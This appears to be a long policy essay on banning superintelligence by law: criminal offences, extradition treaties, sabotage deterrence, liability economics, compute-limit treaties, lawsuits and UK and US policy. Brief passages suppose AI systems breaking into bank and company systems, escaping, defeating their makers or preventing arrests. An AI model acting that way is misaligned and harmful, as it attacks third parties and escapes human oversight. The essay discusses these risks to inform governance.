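It almost certainly is not. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A person who wanted to kill all of humanity would perhaps qualify, since humanity includes every such group, but a developer who wanted to get rich would not. War crimes require a war. Aggression is one state's use of armed force against another, and only people who control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it.

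Crimes against humanity come closest. These are acts such as murder, extermination or torture that the defendant knowingly commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. An "attack" here means committing such acts many times, in line with the policy of a state or an organisation. A company might count as an organisation, and it would certainly have a policy of building the system. But training a model is not a listed act, and the catch-all for "other inhumane acts" covers only those that resemble the listed ones and intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury.

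Even if the finished system killed thousands of people, prosecutors would still have to show that its makers meant this to happen or knew that it would. A chief executive who had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would have admitted knowing about a risk, but would have a good defence because the same estimate implied that catastrophe was unlikely. The Statute is stricter with commanders and other superiors, who can be guilty of failing to stop crimes that they should have known about or chose to ignore. But this applies only if their subordinates have committed one of the listed crimes.

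The Statute's treatment of weapons supports the same conclusion. In 2017 its members made it a war crime to use biological weapons, but not to build or store them. Meselson and Robinson had complained in 2004 that the Statute did not cover developing or stockpiling chemical and biological weapons. If the Court's members have not made it a crime to cultivate anthrax for a weapon, judges are unlikely to find that they implicitly outlawed training a neural network.

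The members would therefore have to amend the Statute, as MIRI's note acknowledges. Any member can propose a new crime. After at least three months, a majority of those voting at the next annual assembly can agree to consider it. Adopting it requires consensus or, failing that, the votes of two-thirds of all members. The new crime then applies only to members that accept it, starting a year after each does so. If a member declines, the Court cannot try the crime when it is committed by that member's nationals or on its territory.

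Aggression shows how long this can take. It was on the list in 1998, but the members did not agree on a definition until 2010, and they barred the Court from acting on it before 2017. They also exempted nationals of countries outside the Court. Without a similar exemption for superintelligence, an American working at a laboratory in London could face trial in The Hague while a citizen of a member state that had refused the amendment could not, and the United States would object strongly.

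### Prosecute or extradite

States can enforce some laws across borders without an international court. Under universal jurisdiction, a state may try certain crimes wherever and by whomever they were committed. But governments can choose not to use this power, and one that wants good relations with a suspect's home country can let the suspect go home.

Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking, torture and the theft of nuclear material take away that choice. A member state that finds a suspect on its territory must either prosecute or extradite them. Meselson and Robinson wanted the same rule for biological and chemical weapons. Their draft convention on preventing and punishing the crime of developing or using these weapons sets out how the rule would work, and a convention on superintelligence could follow the same steps.

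If Larkfield moved to a country that refused to join, its head of research could still face arrest on a trip to Amsterdam. Once someone reports her, the Dutch authorities must investigate and, if the evidence justifies it, detain her or otherwise ensure she stays. They notify the other countries with a claim to try her, such as her country of citizenship. If the Netherlands does not extradite her, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", even though nothing happened on Dutch soil. The prosecutors then decide as they would for any other serious crime, so they can still drop a weak case. The Netherlands could not refuse an extradition request on the ground that the offence was political, but it could refuse if it had substantial grounds to think the request was meant to persecute her for her nationality or opinions.

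A treaty like this could start with a few dozen countries and would not need the Security Council's approval. Each new member would be one more place where violators could not safely go. The treaty would also put pressure on a small group of people. The notes to MIRI's treaty quote David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. If those people could no longer attend a conference in Europe or change planes in Singapore, some would find other work. However, it is disputed how much the prospect of arrest abroad deters people. Luan was also counting only the people he would trust with that budget, and more people than that could do the work.

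The head of research can stay in her own country, and if her government wants the project, it will not arrest her or hand over the documents that a Dutch court would need. Even if she is arrested at an airport, her colleagues can finish the run without her.

The history of the Harvard Sussex draft is not encouraging either. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union working group in January 2002, and that November the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought a UN committee might agree on a text within a year. More than two decades later, it is still a draft. Its supporters had a much easier case to make, because most governments had already promised never to have chemical or biological weapons. Governments have made no such promise about superintelligence, so a criminal convention would have to settle whether to forbid it as well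 as how to punish violations.

### When a government protects the project

All of these schemes depend on governments to make arrests, and the governments that matter most are the least likely to help. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the American government is trying to weaken it, as Quell reported in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign against the Court and said he would press its 125 members to withdraw. By September Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad had announced that they would leave, and the Court had removed its chief prosecutor. Hungary, however, reversed its decision to leave, which Human Rights Watch welcomed in *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026).

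Quell reports that the Trump administration has sanctioned a dozen International Criminal Court staff in retaliation for arrest warrants against Israeli officials and investigations of American personnel in Afghanistan. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member of the Court, which claimed jurisdiction based on where the alleged crimes took place. A prosecutor who wanted to charge an American AI executive over work done in London would have to use the same argument and could expect the same response.

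A government might also run the project itself, or treat a private one as essential to national security. The researchers would then have more to fear from disobeying their own government than from a foreign court. For this reason, some people who want a worldwide ban would put the pressure on states. ControlAI's draft would direct ministers to seek a treaty with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join, but it doesn't specify those measures. Sobel, the British bill's sponsor, admits that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own.

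Sanctions are the obvious measure. Countries could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to a state that allows the forbidden work, and could freeze its companies' assets. This might well work on a small country that had offered Larkfield a home, but it seems less likely to work on the United States, which usually imposes such measures itself. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China again in November. China has kept building AI under those limits for years, with fewer and worse chips. Sanctions also take time to have an effect, and a state that thought it was a few months from superintelligence might decide to put up with them.

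### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a much more forceful approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named the idea after mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

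Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if a country were about to build superintelligence, a rival would want to stop it. The country could dominate everyone else if the project succeeded, and if its makers lost control, the result could be a disaster for the rival too. The rival also has the means to stop it. It could start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on power supplies or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Since every major power knows this, none should expect to race to superintelligence unopposed. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that this already described the situation in 2025. They wanted governments to make it more stable by being clear about how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

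Sabotage is attractive as a way to enforce a ban because it works on states as well as companies, needs no court, and takes effect before the system exists. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, and the threat works even though retaliation would come too late to save anyone. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, so the saboteur has to know from the outside how close the rival is. This is difficult because a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. If the saboteur acts too early, it starts a conflict over a system that wasn't close to superintelligence, and if it waits for certainty, it may be too late.

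Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it, because engineers keep backups and can repair a cooling system. Suppose sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt to build superintelligence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A state that expected to lose nine runs out of ten might still try ten times, especially if it could hide some of them or put them underground.

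Enforcement across borders also risks war. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power, and so would an American strike on one in Inner Mongolia. If a government would never order such a strike, its rival may ignore the threat. If it would, a mistake about what a data centre was doing could kill a great many people. Supporters can answer that cyberattacks come first and would usually be enough, and that even an uncertain threat makes a secret race less attractive. These points seem right, but they are a better argument for two frightened governments to negotiate than for relying on sabotage year after year.

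The British draft would require ministers to prepare for a project abroad that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. They would need a plan to coordinate the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and would have to rehearse it every six months. They would also have to arrange to share information with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The draft does not mention attacking anything, and the country most likely to host such a project is one of those partners.

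### How far the United States and China had got

A worldwide ban would need both the United States and China, which held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). President Xi Jinping visited the White House that month and called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The two governments agreed to continue discussing the technology's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI (Reuters, quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*).

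Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year, and agreed to establish what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

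A channel for communicating about AI could help if one country's system escaped or if a cyberattack looked like sabotage. But none of these announcements would forbid anyone from building anything, and a rule about military decisions would not apply to a company training a model in a private data centre.

Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and were both very interested in it. This is less promising than it sounds, because he may have meant AI in general. In September the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and BigGo Finance notes that Trump did not define the term. If the two countries ever negotiate a ban, they will need another name for what they are banning.

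## The case that punishment comes too late

Prison sentences, extradition requests and sabotage are all responses to a project that has already started. Some people who want to prevent superintelligence think governments should act earlier, by controlling who can get the chips, computing time and know-how needed to build it. They fear that otherwise the authorities may learn of a violation too late to do anything about it.

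Governments face the same choice with ordinary dangers. They mostly leave people to sue over a dog bite or a loose stair, but they inspect nuclear power stations whether or not anything has gone wrong. Economists have a standard explanation for the difference.

### Four conditions for acting early

The legal economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling a risk. Under liability, people decide for themselves how careful to be and pay for any harm they cause. Under regulation, an authority sets safety rules and enforces them even if nobody gets hurt. Shavell thought the choice between them depended on four conditions:

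- whether the authority or the people running the activity know more about its risks
- whether the people who cause harm could pay for all of it
- whether they might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

Two of these clearly favour regulating superintelligence in advance. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a ban fear. The company might also never face a lawsuit, just as a polluter can escape one when an illness takes twenty years to appear and nobody can trace it to the factory. After a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, there might be no plaintiffs or courts left.

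The condition about knowledge favours liability. Engineers at Larkfield, the invented London laboratory, know far more about their model than any inspector would, and a badly informed inspector may forbid harmless work and permit dangerous work. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because the engineers don't know very much either. They didn't know their programming model could break into a simulated bank until they tested it.

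Liability is also usually cheaper to run than regulation. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that a negligence rule has this advantage because courts examine people's conduct only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to check everybody. That saves a lot of money with millions of drivers. It would save much less with the few organisations that can train a leading AI model, and no saving would justify waiting for the harm to occur if that harm is human extinction.

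Shavell concluded that societies have mostly been sensible to use liability for everyday accidents and direct rules for serious hazards to health or the environment. On that reasoning, superintelligence belongs with the serious hazards. But Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and liability gives people too little reason to be careful. The economics therefore supports early controls, but it doesn't suggest that governments should give up penalties.

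Shavell's argument also doesn't quite fit a criminal ban, because he was comparing regulation with payments for harm that has already happened. A criminal court can punish someone for a dangerous act before it harms anyone.

### A harm too large to pay for

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than the $100 million.

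In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do damage L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a company with assets y can't lose more than y, so if it cares only about its average profit, it minimises x + p(x)y. When y is much smaller than L, the company spends too little on care, and if y is small enough it spends nothing.

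Suppose Larkfield has assets of £2 billion and could spend £30 million on a precaution that would cut the chance of a £1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by £10 billion. But Larkfield can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss would fall only from £40 million to £20 million, and the company would spend £30 million to save £20 million.

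Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. If the £30 million precaution counted as proper care, Larkfield would probably pay for it, because doing so would remove the whole £40 million of expected liability. The recklessness offence in ControlAI's draft law works similarly, since a laboratory does not commit it if it acts as a reasonable laboratory would.

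With extinction, this advantage disappears. Nobody would be left to sue, so the company's expected payment is zero however careless it was.

Shavell considered several remedies. Governments could make companies buy insurance, which works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but no insurer could cover human extinction. Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, or make their owners liable too, which would help with a £10 billion disaster but hardly at all with extinction. They could regulate safety directly, as far as they know what to require. They could also threaten prison, which can deter people who have little money to lose.

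The British and American bills rely heavily on prison, but that penalty has a limit too, because a life sentence is the same whether the offender endangered one person or everyone. Threatening to punish a catastrophe also adds very little deterrence. A chief executive who expects superintelligence to kill everyone already has a strong reason not to build it, and one who doesn't expect that won't worry about being punished for it. To have much effect, the law has to punish building the system, or an earlier step, while the courts still function.

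### Mistakes that courts can absorb

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández argues that the law can tolerate some vagueness about murder because civilisation survives a court's mistakes. Wrongly deciding that a killing was manslaughter is tragic, but mainly for the people involved. She does not think a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, can allow the same margin of error.

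Hernández mainly criticises bans that define the forbidden system by its outcome, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Under such a definition, a court would have nothing to measure beforehand. A company could keep arguing that its system was safe, and the only conclusive evidence against it would come too late. She also expects a ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a business expense. She points out that multinationals already legally avoid most of the tax that lawmakers want them to pay, and argues that the world can't accept a ban that is "80% avoided".

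The British and American bills avoid some of these problems by covering development and threatening individuals with prison. But Hernández's point about errors still applies to them, because criminal courts deliberately accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. They convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This is a good principle for crimes like burglary, but letting ten guilty people escape would be terrible if any of them were about to finish a superintelligent system.

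A licensing authority can reverse the burden of proof by refusing permission for a training run until the developer shows that the run is safe. If it wrongly refuses, the developer loses time and money, but nobody goes to prison. The burden of proof seems to deserve more weight than the vagueness of the definition, because even a perfectly clear criminal law would let some guilty people go free.

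Hernández proposes to forbid precursor capabilities, such as the ability to self-replicate or to deceive people systematically, and to hold developers strictly liable, regardless of their intentions or precautions. She wants thresholds as exact as those in nuclear controls, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. But inspectors use that figure as a rough estimate of how much plutonium somebody could make a bomb from, and they try to notice if that much goes missing. It isn't a limit on possession, and Japan lawfully holds tonnes of plutonium under inspection.

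### How low the risk has to be

A simple model shows how few failures a ban could afford. It multiplies four numbers:

yearly risk = capable actors × chance that each would try × share not deterred × share not stopped in time

Suppose twenty companies or governments could build superintelligence, and each has a 5 percent chance of trying in a given year if no law forbids it. Suppose also that penalties deter 90 percent of those attempts, and the authorities stop 80 percent of the rest before they succeed. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They give a yearly risk of a successful attempt of 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

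At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the chance of at least one success in 50 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, although a burglary law that worked this well would be very effective. Keeping the 50-year risk below 10 percent would require a yearly risk of about 0.2 percent, a tenth as high. The table shows some ways to reach that level.

| Capable actors | Chance each would try | Not deterred | Not stopped in time | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
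|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 64% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 1% | 39% |
| 20 | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | just under 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | just under 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% | just under 10% |
| 9 | 5% | 5% | 9% | 0.2% | just under 10% |

Penalties alone would have to deter 99 percent of attempts. The last row looks more achievable because each part of the system has to improve by only about half. Limits on chips and computing power help because they reduce the number of capable actors, which penalties do not.

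The 2 percent estimate could be too high or too low, because multiplying the shares treats them as independent. That assumes people who ignore the penalties are no better or worse at hiding than anyone else. Someone willing to risk life in prison has probably taken more trouble to avoid detection, so the risk could be higher than 2 percent.

The 50-year figure also assumes that each year is independent of the others and has the same known risk. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be 4 percent or zero, the average is still 2 percent, but the 50-year risk falls to about 44 percent. The risk might be zero if, for example, superintelligence is far harder to build than people think. The model also counts successful violations rather than disasters, so it overstates the danger if people could undo some of those violations.

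But the yearly risk will probably rise, because training keeps getting cheaper. If the risk starts at 0.2 percent a year and doubles every two years, the total risk reaches about 14 percent after ten years and about 50 percent after 14. At a constant 0.2 percent, it would take nearly 350 years to reach 50 percent. The doubling time is another illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows how a ban could work at first and then fail within fifteen years, even if the police and courts remained just as effective.

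### MIRI's alternative

The most detailed proposal for acting early is the same MIRI treaty whose notes mention crimes against humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards superintelligence until the technology could be made safe, which might take decades.

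The treaty forbids superintelligence, but most of its rules restrict what is used to build it. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which some leading models had already exceeded by 2025. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first review the code and training data. Smaller runs would need no approval. Models that existed when the treaty took effect could be trained further with at most 10^23 operations.

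To make these limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. "Large" means more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the owners had described it truthfully.

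The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let people do more with the chips they were allowed to keep. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

The treaty treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count chips and operations. This is much more practical than a criminal trial over a forbidden ability, in which prosecutors would have to prove what an unfinished system could do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

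They also want to act before dangerous systems exist because a finished model is much harder to control. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, inspectors have to monitor not only new training but also everything people use the model for. That is more intrusive and may not work.

### What could weaken the agreement

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they admit that new capabilities or methods "could hurt its efficacy". They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, and warn that progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. A completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers,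 and intelligence agencies could easily miss it.

One of Scher and colleagues' assumptions already looks out of date. They wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But METR's November estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues describe as a much harder job.

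The inspection rules would also leave the treaty weakest against the two governments best able to break it, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspicious site would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would mean those two countries. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own secret project, though the other could still use spies and satellites.

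Not all supporters of a halt expect it to be permanent, either. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It predicts that researchers would eventually find much cheaper methods or that somebody would evade the ban, and proposes using the extra time to make humans more intelligent through biotechnology so they could solve the safety problem. Whether or not that would work, a temporary ban makes more sense if people have a plan for the time it gains. In the example where the risk doubles every two years, a ten-year halt carries a 14 percent risk, and a fourteen-year halt carries more than three times that risk.

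### What punishment can still do

Supporters of criminal bans have a good reply to the charge that punishment comes too late. Preparatory offences, like most of those in ControlAI's draft, can be prosecuted before a system is finished.

Punishing attempts also deters more people. *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) explains that if a law punishes only successful attempts, the expected penalty may be too low to outweigh what the offender hopes to gain. Suppose a forbidden training run has a one-in-ten chance of producing superintelligence, and the police have a 50 percent chance of discovering it. If only success is a crime, the managers face a 5 percent chance of punishment, or less, because a superintelligent system might prevent their arrest. If the attempt is a crime, they face a 50 percent chance, so the expected penalty is ten times higher with no improvement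 in detection.

Shavell suggests that a court with full information could punish an attempt as severely as the completed harm. A court with less information should find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. That would be very difficult with superintelligence, since experts disagree about which methods could produce it. The British draft partly avoids the problem by setting the same maximum sentence for deliberate development as for deploying the finished system.

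Courts could also penalise near misses. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) for the larger risk. Developers would then pay for the danger before a catastrophe that they or their victims might not survive.

Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of £10 million. If the same system has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger, a court would need to add £200 million to the damages for that accident to cover that expected cost, because 0.05 × £200 million is £10 million. Larkfield could pay that, and the prospect of paying would give it a reason to be careful from the start.

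But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would be £20 billion, ten times Larkfield's assets, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Near-miss damages also require a near miss, and a system that caused no trouble until it could defeat its makers would not provide one. Such damages seem more useful for making today's companies careful than for stopping the last step to superintelligence. Plaintiffs would at least have cases to bring, such as those over the summer's break-ins by AI systems at other companies.

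Early controls also depend on punishment. A company can ignore a compute limit just as it can ignore a ban on superintelligence, so MIRI's treaty needs national penalties, which may have to be severe, according to its commentary. In practice, MIRI's approach differs from a ban on the finished system in what people get punished for.

This difference matters because most breaches of a chip rule are survivable. Somebody who hid forty H100 chips in a warehouse would need nearly ten months at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. Police who found the warehouse after six months could seize the chips and prosecute the owner, which would deter others as much as it does for any other crime. An authority can safely miss some of these violations, at least while small numbers of chips can't produce anything catastrophic, but it can't safely miss a completed superintelligence. This seems the best argument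 for combining early limits with criminal penalties, and it also supports offences based on precursor capabilities.

### Asking a judge to act first

Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs without any new criminal law. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

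One of the plaintiffs is the Alliance for Secure AI, which had declined to endorse Sanders' criminal ban. An injunction is gentler than a criminal ban in that nobody goes to prison unless they disobey it. But stopping five companies from developing any new models would affect far more work than a ban on superintelligence.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. No court had ruled on the suit when that report appeared the next day.

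The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. An "unlawful" practice under this statute is normally one that breaks some other law, and California has no law against building superintelligence. The plaintiffs could argue that the practice is unfair instead, but private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm they fear is in the future. A judge may also hesitate to stop a whole industry's work when Congress has not, especially as Democrats who want to regulate AI have just won control of Congress.

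If the plaintiffs did win, the judge could order the companies to stop before anyone had built superintelligence, and without finding any individual guilty. A criminal prosecution cannot easily do this. The order would apply to five of the companies most likely to build superintelligence, but their competitors in China and elsewhere could carry on.

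## The case against a criminal ban

Some opponents of the British and American bills reject any ban on superintelligence, because they think it would delay great benefits or give too much power to whoever enforced it. Others would accept a limit on what companies may build but would rather enforce it with licences and inspections, because they expect the threat of prison to lead people to do the work in secret. The British government has mostly avoided choosing between these positions.

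### What the British government wants instead

When Sobel introduced his bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", although Figueiredo noted that the government remained open to narrower measures against national security threats. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill.

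Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, claimed at the Labour Party's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

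The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thinks Narayan overstated the law. Training on other people's work without a licence can infringe copyright, but it usually leads to a lawsuit from the owner rather than a prosecution, and a developer can avoid the lawsuit by buying licences. The argument about data centres is stronger, but a company in London can rent computers abroad.

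On 12 October, Narayan set out what the government would do instead in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The statement doesn't mention Sobel's bill. It promises that the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, will keep testing new models before release, and that there will be a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. It also says ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water.

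The government tabled an amendment to that bill a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help establish how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent more of them, with details left to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order them to test their models, and sanction those that refuse.

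According to Smith, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Larkfield might therefore be covered once a power company bought its programming model. But if Larkfield kept a much more capable model for its own use, it might not count as a supplier, and supporters of a ban worry most about that kind of model. Sobel wants to stop companies building a system if they can't control the risks, but Narayan's advice to them has the same gap as the bill because it covers only release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling them, "do not release the system".

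Even these narrower powers could limit Britain's access to AI models. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States.

By the end of November the government sounded more worried. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. He read part of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript that the Labour MP Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham has called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Sobel told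 the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under human control, as Pinsent Masons reported. If he is right, Burnham's principle would rule out superintelligence, but the police could not enforce it because it includes no offence or penalty.

### Promises and auditors in Washington

President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Cappelletti. His administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Despite its name, the accord is about AI in general.

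Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check them.

The accord has advantages over a bill that Congress is unlikely to pass. It took effect quickly, it applies to most of the American companies that could build superintelligence, and engineers have less to fear from its auditors than from prosecutors. American regulators can also treat breaking a public promise as deceiving consumers, so the commitments may have a little legal force.

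The sponsors of the American bill could reply that companies may not keep voluntary commitments, since they already accuse Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking earlier promises to pause. An auditor can report that a company ignores its own safety rules, but the company can leave a voluntary scheme if following those rules becomes too expensive. The commitments that Reuters describes also set no limit on what anyone may build, so a company could pass every audit while working towards superintelligence.

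### What waiting would cost

A superintelligent system that people could control might cure most diseases, and a ban would make patients wait for those cures. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, examines this delay in an essay on restraining AI development. He discusses a 2026 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most. Bostrom's conclusion holds even if superintelligence built now would almost certainly kill everyone, because it depends on how quickly waiting reduces the danger.

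About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, another year of delay helps people alive today only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points. A year of safety research that lowered the risk from 20 to 18 percent would easily be worth the wait, but a later year that lowered it from 5 to 4.8 percent would not.

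The answer changes if future generations count too. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this at about 0.1 percent a year, so even the improvement from 5 to 4.8 percent would justify another year. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least several years. But he criticises people who want restrictions to continue until there is something like a formal proof of safety, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

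This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than a temporary one, and neither the British nor the American ban on superintelligence has an end date. Supporters can answer that a later legislature could repeal the ban if researchers learned to control such a system, and that the ban would not cover most useful AI. Sobel told the Commons that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" and that superintelligence was different. Carlsmith agrees that less dangerous AI could provide many of the same benefits, but suspects that people would have to give up more than enthusiasts for this approach hope.

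### The power to enforce a ban

Some opponents think the system needed to enforce a ban could be more dangerous than the AI it was meant to prevent. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and there is no known way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. A government that controlled everybody's access to the chips could use that power to stay in office permanently. Supporters of strict chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium, which democracies have accepted for decades. But uranium has only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, so a government can guard it without monitoring the people who use the electricity.

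Carlsmith worries about this too, although much less when enforcement happens within one country. America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve or forbid a project without controlling the AI. This is harder between rival countries. If the United States had to show an international body how its next system worked, it would assume that the Chinese members were passing the details to China. Countries might avoid the problem by merging their work into a single project, or one country might become strong enough to impose the ban on everyone else. Either outcome would put the most powerful AI under the control of very few people.

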